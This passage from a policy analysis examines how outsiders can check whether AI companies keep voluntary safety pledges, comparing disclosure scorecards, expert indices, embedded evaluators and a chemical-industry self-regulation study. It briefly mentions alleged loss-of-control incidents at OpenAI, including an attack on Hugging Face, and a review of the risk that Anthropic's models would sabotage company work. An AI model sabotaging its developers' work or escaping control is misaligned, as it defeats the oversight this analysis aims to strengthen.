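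Internal bodies can also agree with the executives they oversee. Anthropic's rules required its board to approve the new RSP in February 2026, after consulting the Trust, so the directors could have kept the promise to pause. They evidently accepted the case for dropping it. Anthropic kept the Responsible Scaling Officer, the reporting channels and the quarterly updates, but they now apply to a less demanding policy.

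There is no well-documented case of one of these bodies stopping a release that the company's executives wanted. This is weaker evidence of failure than it looks, because a product team that expects a refusal will usually fix the problem before asking, or not ask at all, and neither leaves a public trace. For instance, it isn't publicly clear whether the Safety and Security Committee had any part in OpenAI's decision to shelve GPT-6.1 Astra.

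Staff support may matter more than formal authority in holding a company to a pledge. In 2023 OpenAI's employees used their power to bring back its chief executive. In 2026, according to Korbak and colleagues, 394 of them signed a petition to pace the development of frontier AI. A committee that wanted to delay a model would be in a far stronger position than the directors were in 2023 if those employees supported it. If Korbak and colleagues are right that their former co-workers are now afraid to speak, the committee loses both their support and the information they could provide.

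A lawsuit may reveal how much information OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee has been getting. California sued the company in November, and the state's attorney general, Rob Bonta, alleged that the attack on Hugging Face was one of 80 incidents that showed a loss of control. He also alleged that OpenAI's culture "prioritizes growth and rapid model development over safety and accountability", ITPro reported. If the court orders OpenAI to hand over its internal records, they should show how many of the 80 incidents reached the committee, how long that took, and what the committee did about them.

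## What outsiders can measure

A court may one day see how OpenAI handled its incidents, but for most companies and most pledges, outsiders have only what the companies publish. Several groups have used that material to score companies. The most detailed study of the 2023 White House pledges is by Jennifer Wang, Kayla Huang, Kevin Klyman and Rishi Bommasani. It measures how much evidence companies had published about their safety work, which may differ a great deal from how much work they had done.

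### How a company gets its score

Wang and colleagues took the wording of their 30 indicators directly from the pledges. For each indicator, a company got one point if its own publications, up to 31 December 2024, contained enough evidence that it had done what the indicator described, and zero otherwise. The researchers went through hundreds of documents, some found with an AI search tool. They left out leaks, press reports and outside analysis because they thought it fairer for each company to control its own score.

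Every point counts equally, so a commitment affects a company's score more if the researchers split it into more indicators. Public reporting has seven indicators and protecting model weights has three. A company can therefore gain more than twice as many points from reporting thoroughly on its model as from protecting the model's weights thoroughly.

The table uses Anthropic's score as an example of how the points add up. It follows the results for each indicator in the longer version of the paper by Wang and colleagues.

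| Commitment | Anthropic's points | Why it gained or lost points |
|---|---|---|
| Red-teaming | 3 of 3 | Described tests by staff and outsiders across the listed risks |
| Sharing information | 4 of 4 | Belonged to an industry forum and a consortium set up by a US government body, and gave a US government institute access to its models |
| Protecting model weights | 2 of 3 | Described tools for managing access, but did not say that it restricted access to the weights |
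| Rewarding outsiders who report problems | 2 of 2 | Ran a reward programme that covered jailbreaks |
| Labelling AI-generated audio and images | 4 of 4 | Made no audio or image models, so it got the points by default |
| Public reporting | 7 of 7 | Published model reports on every subject listed |
| Research on risks to society | 2 of 4 | Gave no evidence of work on privacy or of an empowered trust and safety team |
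| Helping with society's greatest challenges | 0 of 3 | Offered courses on using Claude, but did not aim them at students or workers in general |

Anthropic scored 24 of 30 points, or 80%. It received four of those points by default because it makes no audio or image models. Excluding them from both its score and the maximum gives 20 of 26, or 77%. This is the same percentage as Google, which does make audio and image models and had to earn those points. Apple came last with four of 30 points and got none for labelling. If Apple had made no audio or image models, the default points would have doubled its score.

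OpenAI came first with 25 points, or 83%. The average score is 54% in the abstract of the published version, which appeared in the proceedings of an October 2025 conference, but as low as 52% in other versions and passages. The sixteen scores in the published results average 52.5%. These differences are too small to affect any conclusion.

The 17% average for protecting model weights has attracted more concern than any other figure. (A passage in the published results gives 22.9%, but the individual scores produce 17%.) Eleven of the sixteen companies scored zero, and together the sixteen earned eight of a possible 48 points. All eight points went to members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body to which Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI belonged.

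Those six companies averaged 44% on protecting model weights, and the other ten averaged zero. But Wang and colleagues acknowledge that some signatories largely don't develop models, so a pledge to protect weights made little sense for them. They made allowances for companies that had nothing to label, but not for those with few weights to protect, which pulled the overall average down to 17%. For the companies that matter most here, 44% is a fairer summary, though it still means they showed evidence for less than half of what they had promised.

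The forum's six members also scored higher overall, averaging 74% compared with 41% for the rest. Part of this gap comes from the scoring method, which counted membership as evidence for two of the indicators on sharing information. Those two indicators are worth about seven percentage points, so most of the gap has other causes. The members are mostly large companies that publish long reports on their models, and they may also do more safety work, but the scores don't show how much either contributes to the gap.

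### What a score based on disclosure misses

Google got one of the three points on model weights, for limiting which staff had access. It missed the point for keeping the weights in a secure environment because the researchers found no information about how it protected its Gemini models' weights. Amazon got that point because it had described its practices. These scores don't show that Amazon's weights were safer. Google has defended valuable secrets against skilled attackers for many years, and may have disclosed less about how it protected its weights.

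A company can also earn points for doing very little. Google got one for reporting its model's limitations in a short section at the end of a technical report. Cohere got the same point for listing the languages its model supports. Meta got a point for protecting children because it worked with two child safety organisations, although the researchers noted that encryption on its platforms prevents the detection of child sexual exploitation. They had decided to give credit for constructive steps even when a company's other actions undermined those steps.

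The researchers rejected some of the companies' claims. Meta said it had kept its promise to share information with governments and other companies by publishing material about its models, but the researchers gave credit only for sharing information that wasn't already public. They also rejected Salesforce's claim to credit for a programme that rewards people who find security flaws, because the company hadn't said that the programme covered its AI systems.

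The study's decision to ignore press reports mattered most for OpenAI. The company earned the point for advancing safety research even though Fortune had reported by the end of 2024 that it had repeatedly refused to give chips to its Superalignment team.

Suppose Company A, the invented developer, has cut the number of people who can copy its weights from 250 to 40 but publishes nothing about it. A rival still lets 250 people copy its weights but publishes a sentence saying that it limits access to staff whose jobs require it. Only the rival gets the point. If executives care about the score, the cheapest way to raise it is to publish more about their safeguards, without changing them.

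The study is still useful, since a company's silence is a fair reason to ask it questions, but OpenAI's score of 83% doesn't mean that it kept 83% of its promises.

### Why the scorecards disagree

Meta scored 67%, tying for fifth among the sixteen White House signatories. It got a D+ in the Future of Life Institute's July 2026 index of nine companies. METR lists it among twelve companies with a published safety framework, but the Midas Project named it among the companies that had failed to deliver what they promised at Seoul. These findings can all be correct because each group assessed something different.

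The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) grades nine AI companies from A to F. The institute, a non-profit that campaigns on the dangers of advanced AI, collected evidence on 37 indicators in six areas. The evidence ran to 3 June 2026 and included press reports, lawsuits, tests of how models behave, and a survey that five of the companies answered. Seven outside experts graded the companies, weighting the indicators within each area as they chose, and the institute averaged their grades.

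Anthropic came first with a C+, followed by OpenAI and Google DeepMind. Wang and colleagues ranked the same three companies highest, but put OpenAI first. The order probably changed because the experts considered matters that the White House pledges barely touch. They gave no company more than a D+ for its plans to control AI systems that equal or surpass people, and they marked companies down for lawsuits over deaths and for retaliating against staff. The experts also held companies to an absolute standard, whereas Wang and colleagues checked only whether a company had met a minimum.

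Much of the index therefore doesn't measure whether companies keep their word. A company could fulfil every promise it had made and still get an F if it had promised little. The index does detect companies backing away from pledges to pause, which a score based on the 2023 text can't do because that text contains no such promise. The institute reported that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or dropped pledges to pause on their own as risks grew.

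Some of the indicators also reflect what the Future of Life Institute wants from companies. One records whether a company answered the institute's survey, and another whether it endorsed an October 2025 statement calling for a ban on developing superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that it would be safe. A company can therefore lose credit for thinking such a ban would be a mistake. One of the experts also runs Encode, the advocacy group that disputed OpenAI's reading of its own framework. The institute chose the experts for their expertise and lack of conflicts of interest, and there is no sign that any of them graded unfairly, but their views will have influenced the grades.

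Unlike Wang and colleagues, the institute left out companies' investment in protecting model weights, because companies so rarely disclose it. This avoids treating nondisclosure as failure, but it also means that a company can't lose marks for neglecting one of its most important promises.

The disagreement about the Seoul pledges is simpler. METR (2025) counted twelve published frameworks that March, ten of them from the original sixteen signatories. But the Midas Project (2025) graded the same sixteen companies in its Seoul Commitment Tracker and found that ten had not publicly fulfilled every part of the pledge.

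METR listed documents, while the Midas Project checked their contents. Six of the sixteen companies had published no framework of the promised kind. The Midas Project probably counted all six as failures, in which case four more had published something it considered incomplete. Meta and xAI are both on METR's list, but the Midas Project named them among the companies that fell short. Its tracker gave six companies an F, and the best grade was Anthropic's B-.

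Low grades of this kind could mean that the graders expect too much. *Evaluating AI Companies' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, 2025) reports that a company that adopted all the best practices already in use at its peers would score 51%, almost three times the median. The standard is demanding, since even that company would get only about half marks. But it doesn't fully explain the typical company's low score, which could be much higher if the company copied what its competitors already do.

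The Brennan Center, a policy institute at New York University, studied a different pledge. In February 2024, 27 technology companies promised at a security conference in Munich to limit deceptive AI-generated content about elections. A year later, the Brennan Center's *Tech Companies Pledged to Protect Elections from AI* (2025) compared what the companies had reported on eight commitments. They could report to a US senator, on the pledge's website, and to the Brennan Center. About 85% told the senator something, but fewer than half used either of the other two channels.

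For *How Tech Companies Performed on Their Promises to Protect Elections from AI* (2025), the Brennan Center accepted what the companies wrote as true and rated how completely they had answered. As a result, Google got two different ratings for its promise to educate the public. In one report, Google said that it supported media literacy efforts, and the Brennan Center rated the promise as partly met. In its letter to the senator, Google described a €25 million investment and information panels about elections, and it got the top rating because this answer had more detail.

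The lowest rating covered both promises that a company hadn't kept and promises it hadn't mentioned. Almost two-thirds of these ratings went to companies that had sent no report on that occasion. Those companies clearly neglected their promise to be transparent, but the ratings give little evidence of what they did to stop deceptive content.

| Scorecard | Question it answers | Evidence | Best result |
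|---|---|---|---|
| Wang and colleagues | Do a company's publications show that it did what it promised the White House? | Companies' own documents to the end of 2024 | OpenAI, 83% |
| Future of Life Institute | How good do experts think a company's safety practices are? | Company documents, a survey, press reports and model tests to June 2026 | Anthropic, C+ |
| The Midas Project | Did a company publish everything it promised at Seoul? | Published policies in February 2025 | Anthropic, B- |
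| Brennan Center | How fully did a company report on its promises about elections? | Companies' own reports to early 2025 | Several companies reported progress on many commitments |

The Brennan Center also asked companies about the White House pledges and published their replies (Brennan Center, 2025), although its review doesn't rate the companies. The replies suggest that asking companies directly wouldn't solve the problem. As evidence that it was keeping its promise to share information about risks, Google cited its signing of the Seoul commitments, another set of voluntary pledges. Amazon explained how customers could protect their data but didn't mention the weights of its own models.

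### Letting somebody inside

Someone has to see the access list to know whether 40 or 250 people can copy Company A's weights. Checking self-graded goals, such as those on Anthropic's Roadmap, also requires internal information, because outsiders can compare the grades with the goals' published wording but not with the work itself.

Companies let outsiders test their models before release, but the Future of Life Institute found that almost none had a genuinely independent review of their safety evaluations. Google DeepMind and OpenAI paid their outside testers. Other companies disclosed little about whether testers were free to publish their findings. Readers have no good way to tell whether a tester is being honest when that tester depends on the company for income and needs its permission to publish.

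The timing of tests also matters. OpenAI told the institute that outside testing had finished only after "some period of broad internal use". Outside testers can do little to prevent harm from a model that staff already use widely. This is a serious gap because some of the worst incidents of 2026 happened in training and testing.

Anthropic's plan for its Risk Reports goes further than model testing, as outsiders would judge the company's reasoning. When it introduced the reports in February 2026, Anthropic said independent experts would review them in certain circumstances. The reviewers would see a version with few or no redactions and publish their assessment. Anthropic said its models did not yet require such a review but that it was already trying out the process.

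Anthropic selects the reviewers, subject to the approval of the Long-Term Benefit Trust. This is better than leaving the decision to the executives whose work they review, though the reviewers still know that Anthropic may not invite them back.

A precedent for such a review is METR's October 2025 assessment of a trial report by Anthropic on the risk that its models would sabotage the company's work. METR agreed with the main conclusion, that the risk was very low, but disagreed with parts of the argument. Readers learn more from this than from another favourable statement by Anthropic, because METR was free to say where it found the reasoning weak.

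An outside reviewer who receives a report starts from the company's own account. Suppose Company A reports that any copying of the model weights sets off an alert. A good reviewer will ask how often staff have tested the alert, but is much less likely to discover that an engineer switched it off in March if the people who wrote the report didn't know. At Anthropic, the 200 or more employees who receive the full report might notice such an error because they know more about the company than outside reviewers do, but they are less independent.

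Evaluators who work inside the company could have both. On 12 September 2026, in an essay on slowing AI development, Dario Amodei committed Anthropic to embedding outside evaluators. Sam Altman promised that OpenAI would do the same, according to the news agency ANI in *Sam Altman, Elon Musk endorse Dario Amodei's suggestion to slow pace of AI development...* (2026).

OpenAI chose its four assessors itself, and it limits how freely its employees can talk to those from Apollo Research. METR, another of the four, had a technical contact during the Hugging Face investigation who was among the safety researchers OpenAI later dismissed. Whatever the reason for the dismissal, an evaluator that relies on a few helpful employees can lose them suddenly.

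As of late November, Anthropic had not published its promised proposal on who should pay embedded evaluators and what they may see. The appointments at OpenAI are too recent to judge by their results.

The right to publish will probably matter most. An embedded evaluator at Company A might count 130 names on the access list when the company has promised 40. If the evaluator may tell only management, the public learns nothing. If the company must approve publication, it can delay until it has removed the extra 90 people and then describe the problem as solved. A better contract would give the company a fixed time, perhaps 30 days, to redact details that could help a thief. The evaluator could then publish the rest and say how much the company had redacted.

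The contract should also last for a fixed term, so that a company can't end it because it dislikes the findings. Without such provisions, embedded evaluators stay only as long as the company wants them, unlike assessors with a statutory right of access.

### Whether the company would have acted anyway

Even an evaluator with full access would at first learn only what the company did. To tell whether a pledge made a difference, the evaluator would also need to know what the company would have done without it.

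In July 2024, a year after the first seven companies signed the White House pledges, MIT Technology Review asked them what they had done, and six replied. According to the Benton Institute's summary of the magazine's article, *AI companies promised to self-regulate one year ago. What’s changed?*, companies were doing more red-teaming and more to mark AI-generated content. Rishi Bommasani, who reviewed the replies for the magazine, said it was unclear what the pledges had changed and whether the companies would have taken these steps anyway.

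Transformer's *AI companies are falling short on their promises to the White House*, published around the same time, made a different complaint from Bommasani's, that the companies' adherence was "patchy". Perfect adherence wouldn't have resolved Bommasani's complaint, and the pledge could have changed a good deal even if companies only partly kept it.

The companies' own accounts give some support to his doubt. Google told the Brennan Center that its work on the White House pledges built on work it had begun in 2014. If a company was already moving in the promised direction, it would have done some of what it did after signing anyway. Wang and colleagues can't say how much, because they scored the companies only once, more than a year after most had signed.

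### How researchers tested a pledge in the chemical industry

Researchers have studied this question in the chemical industry. In 1984 a gas leak at a pesticide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people, and public trust in chemical companies collapsed. At the end of the decade the main trade association for US chemical producers adopted a programme called Responsible Care. Members had to commit to principles and practices on safety and pollution, but during the years studied the association didn't punish those that fell short. In this respect the programme resembled the 2023 AI pledges.

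Andrew King and Michael Lenox's *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* (2000) tested whether the programme had reduced pollution. It compared members with chemical companies outside the association, using data from 1987 to 1996 to cover both groups before and after the programme began.

They measured toxic emissions, which US law required factories above a certain size to report each year whether or not their owners had joined. They gave more weight to more poisonous chemicals. They also compared each factory's emissions with the amount expected for a factory of its size in the same line of business, since a large plant can pollute more than a small one even if its managers are more careful.

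King and Lenox found no evidence that Responsible Care made its members improve faster. Members improved more slowly than non-members. They concluded that effective industry self-regulation is difficult without explicit penalties, because some companies will join for the reputation and leave the work to others.

The comparison group changed the conclusion. Suppose, using invented figures, that members cut their emissions by 30% over the period and similar non-members cut theirs by 40%. Someone who looked only at the members would credit the programme with a 30% cut. The comparison suggests that the programme achieved nothing, since companies outside it did better. New laws, cleaner equipment or public pressure could have produced the cuts in both groups.

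The study has two limitations. Companies chose whether to belong to the association, so members may have differed from non-members in ways that affected how quickly they could improve. And if non-members copied good practices from members, the comparison would make the programme look less useful than it was. Copying would be a bigger problem in a study of AI, where companies copy one another quickly and Anthropic counts imitation by rivals among the benefits of its policy.

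### What the same test would need for AI

A comparison group is hard to find because nearly all the companies that built the most capable models in 2023 signed the White House pledges. Mistral, DeepSeek and xAI didn't, but they differ from the signers in other ways. Mistral and DeepSeek work under different laws, and xAI has no record from before the pledges because it was announced the month they began. The signing dates help a little, because researchers could check whether each company's practices changed soon after it signed. Seven companies signed in July 2023, eight in September and Apple in July 2024. But the first two groups signed only two months apart, and Apple is only one company.

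Outsiders could also compare practices within the same company that the pledge does and doesn't cover. The 2023 pledge covers model weights but not, for example, the code that engineers write to train models. Suppose that Company A cut the number of people with access to its weights soon after signing, but left access to its training code unchanged. That would suggest the pledge had some influence. The evidence would be weaker if the weights had also become more valuable that year, because the company would have had a reason to protect them anyway.

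Researchers would also need an outcome to measure, and AI has no measure of harm equivalent to tonnes of toxic waste. Counting incidents would be misleading, because a company that monitors its models closely will discover more incidents. If a company improves its monitoring and its reported incidents rise from five a year to twenty, it may have become safer. Tests by outsiders would work better if the testers used the same methods at every company. They could measure how many hours a skilled team needs to get dangerous answers out of a model, or stage attempts to copy the model's weights and record what share the company detects.

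Those tests would have to cover companies that signed nothing, which is the hardest part to arrange without a law. King and Lenox could measure the emissions of non-members only because the government required every large factory to report them. A company that declined to sign a pledge is unlikely to agree to a test of whether pledges work. California's SB 53 requires large developers to report incidents whether or not they have signed a pledge, but it covers only narrow categories of incidents, and the reporting began long after the 2023 pledges.

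Measuring changes in outcomes would also require a baseline. Companies may still have access lists and security budgets from early 2023, and an embedded evaluator could ask to see them. Researchers could also score the companies' archived web pages from before July 2023 using Wang and colleagues' indicators. That would show whether disclosure improved after the companies signed, but not whether safety did. The Future of Life Institute keeps most of its indicators the same between editions, so its index can show changes over time. Between the last two editions, Meta rose from sixth to fourth and xAI fell from fourth to seventh. But the index began after the first pledges, and a change in rank doesn't show what caused it.

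With so few companies, one unusual case could decide the result of any statistical comparison, so dated internal documents would also be valuable. Suppose Company A's security plan from June 2023, a month before it signed, already set a limit of 40 people. The pledge would then deserve little credit, except perhaps for stopping the company from dropping the plan. If the limit first appeared in a budget request that August, and the request cited the pledge, the case for the pledge's influence would be much stronger. Karnofsky's testimony is evidence of this kind, but it depends on one person's memory and judgement, whereas an outsider could check a document.

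The Joint Commitment offers a chance to collect some of this evidence from the start. Its signatories have until 31 January 2027 to set minimum standards for their controls. Before then, each could have its auditor record how well the existing controls work, even if the results stay confidential for a year or two. Most of the companies had already promised or built parts of what the Joint Commitment asks for, so the auditor should also record what each had planned before September 2026. After January, the companies will begin changing their controls to meet the new standards, which will make it much harder to tell how well the old ones worked.
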